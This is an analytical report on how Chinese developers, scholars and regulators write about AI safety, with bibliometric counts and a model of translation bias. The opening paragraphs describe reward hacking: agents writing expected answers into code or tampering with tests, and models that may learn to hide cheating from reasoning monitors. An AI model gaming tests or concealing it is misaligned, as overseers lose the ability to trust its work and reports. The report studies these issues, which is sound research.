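DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking by agents, a problem closer to loss of control. Reward hacking means getting the reward for a task without doing the task properly. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write the expected answers straight into their code or tamper with the tests that check it, sometimes after being told not to.

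Developers have a strong commercial reason to fix reward hacking, because customers won't pay for a program that only appears to work. It therefore fits best under reliability, though it also matters for loss of control, because an agent that has learned to fool its tests is harder to supervise. In one study that MIRI cites, the model explained the trick in its written reasoning in 72% of episodes. Monitors could catch many cheats by checking that reasoning, but not the cheats it doesn't mention. A developer that punishes only the cheating it notices may also teach a model to hide it better.

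Zhipu has written about the same problem. In its technical blog for GLM-5.2, it called training on code especially vulnerable to reward hacking, and it returned to the problem in the footnotes of the GLM-5.3 card. For the CyberGym test, Zhipu deleted the projects' version histories and blocked most websites "to prevent the agent from cheating". In another test, it used fixed rules and a second language model to catch unauthorised downloads. None of this appears under a heading about safety, so a reader looking for Chinese writing on deceptive AI would probably miss it.

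Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, had also restricted offensive cyber use by late October, according to Concordia AI. In Zhipu's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed 70 of the 869 ExploitGym tasks, more than GLM-5.2 but far fewer than GLM-5.3. Outsiders can test such restrictions by asking the model for help with an attack, but not what happens to copies that others have modified, so Moonshot faces the same limit as Zhipu wherever it releases weights.

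On the scales used for other documents, the company writing sorts as follows:

| Writing | Main class | Deepest treatment of frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unicom white paper | Data and system security | Loss of control: mention |
| China Telecom's agent white paper | Data and system security | Loss of control, broadly defined: probably discussion |
| Ant Group's test of R1 | Content security | None |
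| Zhipu on GLM-5.3 | Severe misuse | Concrete measure: a dated delay in releasing the weights |
| Moonshot's cyber curbs | Severe misuse, if they cover large attacks | Measure that outsiders can test |
| DeepSeek on reward hacking | Reliability | Loss of control: at least discussion |

### Is safety just compliance?

Shortly before these cases, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gave a much less flattering account of Chinese developers. In this report for the Asia Society, an American institution, four experts on Chinese technology assessed the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Alvin Wang Graylin writes that China's frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority of its own. Graylin found little attention to weapons misuse and almost none to loss of control.

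Graylin bases this on conversations with unnamed people at the conference. Some were close to the regulators and said safety meant security and control of information. Others argued that American limits on chip exports make Chinese AI less safe, because a lab with too little computing power will test less thoroughly. That may be true, but a company that wanted more chips would also have a reason to say it. The conversations are useful evidence of how people in the industry talk about safety, but weaker evidence of what each lab does.

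In the same report, Paul Triolo writes that the Chinese understanding of safety is beginning to widen beyond social stability to include loss of control and weapons. His account conflicts with Graylin's less than it seems to, because Triolo relies largely on research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Lab, while Graylin is judging companies. Triolo also finds little public evidence that the Shanghai lab can demand access to a company's model before release.

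An event earlier that month supports Graylin. With new rules on humanlike AI about to take effect, Alibaba said it would take the agent features of its Qwen chatbot offline until it could work out how to comply. ByteDance then did the same with its chatbot Doubao, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026). Two of China's largest technology companies gave up popular kinds of features because of a regulation, while no comparable rule required Zhipu's two-week wait.

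GLM-5.3 is therefore an exception to Graylin's claim, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks. At the conference, Xi Jinping had just made his first known reference to loss of control of AI, though according to DigiChina's *Forum*, it wasn't clear whether he meant what alignment researchers mean by it. Graylin also cites news reports that officials were considering export controls on advanced models. Zhipu depends on releasing its models openly, so it had an interest in showing officials that it could do this responsibly, though the precaution could also be real.

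Graylin's narrower claim, that loss of control is largely absent from the labs' priorities, fits the cases better. Zhipu and Moonshot were both concerned with people who might use a model for cyberattacks. DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is closer to loss of control, but it would make commercial sense even without that concern. Concordia AI reported in October that ByteDance had set up a new safety department, but its existence doesn't show which risks it will work on.

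Company writing may also understate what the labs do about frontier risks. In *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’*, Chow cites a person familiar with the matter who said that DeepSeek had run internal tests for such risks. Chinese companies, unlike American developers, don't publish findings from these tests. If the source is right, DeepSeek has done more than its publications show, but outsiders can't tell whether the tests were any good or whether a bad result would have delayed a release.

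## Counts across the literature, and what databases and translators miss

Chinese scholars have counted publications on AI ethics, generative AI and data security, and foreign analysts have counted papers on frontier safety. None of these counts gives the share of Chinese-language writing that deals with frontier risks, and estimates of that share will vary with the databases or translations used. Outsiders also can't count the safety tests that companies keep private.

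### What Chinese scholars have counted

A bibliometric study collects articles from a database and uses software to identify their main subjects. The broadest one, *中国人工智能研究热点与趋势* ("Hotspots and trends in Chinese AI research"), covers 2017 to 2023 in CSSCI, an index of leading Chinese social science journals. It reports rapid growth from 2018 and four main subjects: AI ethics, changes in management, education policy and the legal regulation of AI. It lists the digital economy, ethical dilemmas, the status of AI machines and the labour market as likely subjects of future work. An article on loss of control could fit under ethical dilemmas, along with articles on many other topics.

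Other studies cover narrower subjects. *基于CiteSpace的国内生成式人工智能研究可视化分析* (2025) ("A visual analysis of Chinese research on generative AI") covers research on generative AI in "core" journals, the more reputable ones. Zhang Qi and Chen Yujie (2025) look at the use of generative AI in higher education. *基于CiteSpace的智慧安全研究进展可视化分析* ("A visual analysis of research on smart safety") covers research on using digital technology to prevent accidents. *关于人工智能全球治理的分析* ("An analysis of global AI governance"), by Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), covers international governance.

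| Subject | Database | Articles | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | CNKI, core journals | 486 | Large models, human–machine collaboration, higher education, data security, agile governance |
| Generative AI in higher education | CNKI | 344 | University reform, teaching methods, digital transformation, risk governance |
| Smart safety | CNKI, core journals, 2003–2023 | 148 | Smart cities, smart mines, information security, public safety, smart supervision |
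| Global AI governance | Web of Science | 920 | Ethical principles, law and policy, technical challenges and applications |

No row has loss of control, weapons misuse or alignment as a main topic. Ge and colleagues mention alignment, but in a recommendation for future work on a global framework for AI's values. Data security is a main topic for generative AI and also has its own study. *融合BERTopic和大语言模型的大数据安全与治理主题演化研究* (2025) ("The evolution of topics in big-data security and governance") covers core-journal articles from 2012 to 2024.

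Content security is also missing from the main topics. Judging by these studies, most Chinese academic writing on AI and its risks is about ethics, education, law and data. Most pages of CAICT's January report likewise fell outside both frontier risk and content security.

The ethics literature alone is large. *人工智能伦理的研究现状、前沿演进与治理对策* ("AI ethics: research, trends and governance") analyses 1,365 CNKI articles from 2014 to 2024. *基于CiteSpace的人工智能伦理风险研究进展* ("Progress in research on the ethical risks of AI") compares CNKI with Web of Science over the same years. It finds that Chinese authors put more weight on ethics in education and on governance, while foreign authors put more on medical ethics and mental health, emphases that have little to do with AI systems escaping control.

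*A Review of Artificial Intelligence Risks in Social Science Research* (Du and Yuan, 2022) is an exception. It lists existential risk as one of four kinds that scholars study, alongside technical, ethical and social risks. Du and Yuan work in Guangdong, but they wrote the review in English.

These methods can easily miss rare subjects. CiteSpace, the software behind most of these studies, links keywords that appear in the same article and groups those with the strongest links. If ten of the 486 articles on generative AI were about loss of control but had different keywords, the subject could be missing from the results. *基于BERTopic的生成式人工智能主题图谱与演化分析* (2025) ("A topic map of generative AI") uses a newer method, which turns each text into numbers that represent its meaning and looks for dense groups of similar texts. It found 20 topics, with education at the centre and risk governance slowly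 rising. But a handful of scattered articles wouldn't form a dense group, so this method could miss them too.

### What foreign analysts have counted

The best-known count of frontier work is in Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months to spring 2024, up from an average of six a month over the previous seven months, or about 130 papers over the 13 months. The count is now out of date, and Concordia AI released a new edition of the report in July 2026.

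This count covers papers by Chinese authors, whatever language they wrote in. Concordia AI included only papers about large models or AI for scientific research, so "frontier" refers to the type of model rather than the type of risk. Its examples therefore include work on watermarks and deepfakes, and the FLAMES benchmark, which tests for Chinese values such as harmony. If the papers were sorted by harm, these would belong under content security or social effects. The same rule excludes research on smaller models, even when that research is about loss of control.

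*The State of AI Safety in China* also reports that several influential industry associations had set up AI safety projects that focused mainly on content and data security. This is a judgement about the organisations rather than a count of their publications, and it is partly out of date because the industry alliance's benchmark has since added a frontier dimension.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University has a much larger count of 6,772 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a Chinese organisation, or 12% of the world total. The United States had 11,829, but China's output grew by 365% over the period, compared with 66% for the United States. ETO counts only articles in English, so these figures don't cover Chinese-language journals.

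If China's output grew at a steady rate, ETO's total implies about 160 English-language safety articles a month around the time Concordia AI was finding 15 on frontier safety. Frontier work would then be roughly a tenth of what Chinese researchers published on AI safety in English. The two organisations use different definitions, so the true figure could easily be half or double that. But even in English, most Chinese safety research at the time was probably not about frontier risks.

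*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 policy documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. It excludes think-tank reports, so its results don't cover CAICT's work. Some of its sources come from Concordia AI's report, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper also shows that dangerous capabilities can come under the heading of content security, so a count by headings would put a rule against weapons instructions in the same class as a rule against political satire.

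For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) searched in Chinese, starting with 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence") and adding terms they came across, such as 生存风险 ("existential risk") and 对齐 ("alignment"). Of the seven Chinese statements they quote on safety and security, five are about extreme risks and two about forbidden content. That ratio reflects their selection, since they looked for statements acknowledging extreme risks and prioritized those by senior people. They say their search was not systematic.

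Their method did find a passage that a count of whole documents would miss. In its 2024 requirements for generative AI, which are mostly about content, TC260 also tells providers to be cautious with models that can deceive humans, or copy or modify themselves. One sentence like that is good evidence that the drafters had heard of the risk, but we can't infer much from it about how important they thought the risk was.

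In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) conclude, without a count, that China's current measures mainly target content and security harms. They favour stronger rules on catastrophic risks, so they have reason to notice any that exist.

### Why keywords go wrong

A keyword can match articles that have little to do with AI safety, as the smart safety study shows. Its 148 articles have 安全 (*anquan*) in their subject and often involve AI, but many are about mines and city management. The term "risk governance" has the same problem. In Zhang and Chen's study of universities, it is more likely to refer to problems with student essays than to AI agents escaping human control.

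A search for 人工智能安全 ("AI safety" or "AI security") also finds *人工智能安全研究综述*, a review of threats to AI systems and ways to fix them. Its English title uses "security", which suits the contents. Other translations are less helpful:

| Chinese article | English title | What else the reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| Gui (2024) on AI governance | "Safety" | "Security characteristics" in the abstract |
| Sheng, Liu and Yao (2026) on 内容安全 | "Content safety" | "Content security" in the abstract |
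| Jia and colleagues on large language models | "Security" | A classification of attacks and failures |
| Li, Qi and Fang on generative AI | "Safety" | A trial on AI that assists doctors |

The last two articles come from the same journal and share two authors, Qi Jiayin and Fang Binxing. Neither is mainly about loss of control, and a foreign reader who searched English titles for "safety" would find only one of them. That search would also miss *数智赋能的生成式人工智能(GenAI)安全治理研究现状计量分析* (陈 and 陈, 2026), a bibliometric study of the *anquan* governance of generative AI. The study is very close to the subject of Chinese AI safety writing, but its English title uses the term "security governance".

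The ambiguity also affects official texts. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues infer that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. Its listing alongside such disasters supports their inference, but the phrase alone doesn't, because *anquan* would also cover a stolen database. The same list includes network data security.

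Researchers could get a better count by drawing 500 articles at random from all those in CNKI that mention AI together with safety, risk or governance, and having two people sort each one by the harm it describes. If 3% were about frontier risk, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a rare subject from a common one. The sorting would take a few weeks.

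### What databases leave out

Web of Science and Scopus, the two main Western databases of academic articles, cover only some Chinese journals. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Governance*, compare a decade of Chinese and foreign research. Their journal lists six databases that index it, including CNKI and Scopus but not Web of Science. Someone who searched only Web of Science could miss their article, and someone who used Scopus would depend on the wording of its English title and abstract.

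Some Chinese authors work from Western databases. Ge and colleagues wrote in Chinese for a Chinese science-funding journal, but all 920 articles in their sample come from Web of Science. Jia and colleagues likewise built their classification of risks from searches in English. Both articles therefore mostly describe foreign research rather than the views of Chinese scholars.

CNKI is the obvious alternative, but readers outside China can't see all of it. In spring 2023 it told universities and libraries abroad that it would cut off access to parts of its service, including dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks. The loss of dissertations may matter most here, because a doctoral student working on deceptive models would probably explain the work at greater length in a thesis than in any article, and at most Chinese universities the thesis would be in Chinese.

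Other documents never enter an academic database. Institutes, companies and standards bodies often announce their work on WeChat, China's main messaging app, and some of it appears nowhere else. Search engines index these posts poorly, and account owners can delete them. Nobody knows whether a larger share of them concerns frontier risks than of journal articles. Many are probably notices about training courses, test registration and certificates, which would raise the share about compliance. But a laboratory could also describe in a post an incident that it would never write up for a journal.

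Some findings reach foreign readers indirectly. CAICT's November 2025 report included the Peking University result about the phrase that sent DeepSeek's R1 into endless reasoning. ChinAI relayed it in English and linked to coverage on Anquan Neican, a Chinese cybersecurity platform. A reader who relied on journals would not have seen the result until someone wrote an article about it.

### How Jeffrey Ding missed the coding tests

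Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, reads Chinese and had followed CAICT's safety benchmark since its launch. In mid-2025 he checked whether CAICT was still maintaining it and concluded from the update on hallucination that the benchmark's scope was shrinking.

Ding warned in the same issue that the search might have missed something, and gave an example. SuperCLUE, whose safety benchmark seemed dormant, had published a separate security benchmark with a police research institute in December 2024, but the old benchmark's page didn't link to it.

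Ding repeated the conclusion in a later issue of ChinAI, about the slides of CAICT's January 2026 report. He then read the November 2025 report, found the tests of 15 coding models, and told readers that he had "wrongly determined" that the benchmark had shrunk.

The first mistake is understandable, because CAICT released the coding ratings in July 2025 and they may not have been public when Ding first looked. By the later issue they had been out for months, and the full January report describes the coding test, although the slides may not. Ding also compared one quarterly update with the whole original benchmark, and a single update may not show everything the benchmark covers.

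Even Ding, who is skilled and patient, missed a test of this size, so a subject's absence from translations is weak evidence that it is absent from Chinese writing. The document Ding missed was CAICT's best evidence on a frontier risk, and the error made Chinese testing appear to cover such risks less than it did.

### Who translates, and what they choose

A small number of people and organisations supply most of what foreigners read. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, summarises policy documents and research. ChinAI translates one or two articles at a time, and CSET translates official texts in full. These groups overlap with those that study the literature. ETO, which counted the English-language articles, is part of CSET, and Ding, who writes ChinAI, is a co-author of Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison of policy documents.

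Concordia AI selects its material mainly for readers who care about frontier risks. Of the 12 posts it published between 22 May and 29 October 2026, seven have a headline or subheading that uses the word "frontier" or names a danger such as loss of control, and none has one that mentions content security. This focus is reasonable for a specialist newsletter, but readers can't judge from its headlines what Chinese officials spend their time on.

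The effect is clearest in two newsletters' summaries of CAICT's November report. The opening summary in AI Safety in China covers the cyber risks of coding models and the fairly low priority CAICT gave to loss of control, but omits CAICT's tests of content. ChinAI also leads with the coding models, but then reports the sensitive material in R1's reasoning and the rise in harmful output from another model.

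Concordia AI also judges documents by how much they contain on its own subject, frontier risks. AI Safety in China noted that TC260's emergency guidelines contain little on these risks. Zhang and colleagues describe more of the guidelines' content: ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and a four-stage response. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks, which could count as severe misuse if they were large.

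Concordia AI takes part in the events it reports. In July 2025 it and the Shanghai AI Lab published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Zhang and colleagues describe. For cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, the framework sets "yellow lines", which call for extra precautions, and "red lines", which can stop a model's development or release. Concordia AI knows the field well, but it also has an interest in showing that the field is growing. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, still carries news that doesn't serve that interest. It reported that CAICT ranked loss of control low, and it has given its top headline to a ban on virtual partners for minors.

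Other channels have the opposite emphasis. HRIC (2026), the monthly digital rights report of the group Human Rights in China, covers censorship and surveillance. Its July issue presents China's new international AI alliance alongside the political restrictions in Chinese models. In the same month, Concordia AI ran a special edition on safety news from the World AI Conference. Both accounts could be accurate, but someone who read only the first would form a very different idea of what China means by safe AI than someone who read only the second.

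Reader demand also affects what gets translated. ChinAI sometimes lets its readers vote on what to translate next, and one such vote led Ding to the November report. Articles on power-seeking AI attract more interest abroad than guidance on filing an algorithm with a provincial office, though such guidance may affect a Chinese developer's everyday work more.

### If frontier research appears in English

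Translators choose from work published only in Chinese, which is probably not typical of Chinese research. If researchers tend to publish work on frontier risks in English, Chinese-language writing will appear to focus more on content security than Chinese research as a whole does.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose that Chinese researchers produce 1,000 pieces of work on AI safety, and that they publish 80% of their work on frontier risks in English but only 10% of their work on content security.

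| Invented example | All work | In English | Only in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier risks | 100 (10%) | 80 (20%) | 20 (3%) |
| Content security | 400 (40%) | 40 (10%) | 360 (60%) |
| Neither | 500 (50%) | 280 (70%) | 220 (37%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

In the example, frontier risks make up 10% of all the work but only about 3% of the Chinese-only part, while content security rises from 40% to 60%. The difference comes entirely from where people publish, not from people caring less about frontier risks when they write in Chinese.

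The size of the distortion depends on one ratio:

odds of frontier work in Chinese = odds in all work × (share of frontier work left in Chinese ÷ share of other work left in Chinese)

In the example, 20% of frontier work stays in Chinese, compared with about 64% of other work, so counting only Chinese-language work lowers the ratio of frontier work to other work by roughly two-thirds. If the two shares were equal, there would be no distortion.

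Translation can then give the opposite impression. If translators pick half of the 20 frontier pieces and one in 20 of the others, they produce 39 translations, of which about a quarter concern frontier risks. Someone who read only the translations would think frontier risks were about eight times as common a subject in Chinese-language writing as they are.

Some evidence supports the main assumption. The frontier safety papers that Concordia AI picked out in early 2025 all had English titles. Zhang and colleagues make recommendations to Chinese regulators, and four of the six researchers are at Chinese universities, but they wrote in English for a conference in Montreal. But researchers also publish content tests in English, including FLAMES and *Chinese SafetyQA*. Some groups, such as the alignment researchers at Peking University, publish in both languages, which makes the Chinese-only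 category smaller and harder to define.

The argument also has a limit, because the frontier share of all research must lie between the share in English and the share in Chinese. If it was around a tenth in English in early 2024, as the comparison of Concordia AI's and ETO's counts suggests, and lower in Chinese, then it was below a tenth overall. Publishing habits could make a subject that accounts for 6% of the work look like 2%, but a research community couldn't have spent half its time on frontier risks without the counts being much higher. Newer counts might raise the upper limit, because Chinese research on agents and deception has grown since then.

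The argument also doesn't work for documents that would be in Chinese regardless of subject. TC260 writes all its standards in Chinese, so publishing habits can't explain why none of the 31 risks in its April 2025 standard concerns loss of control.
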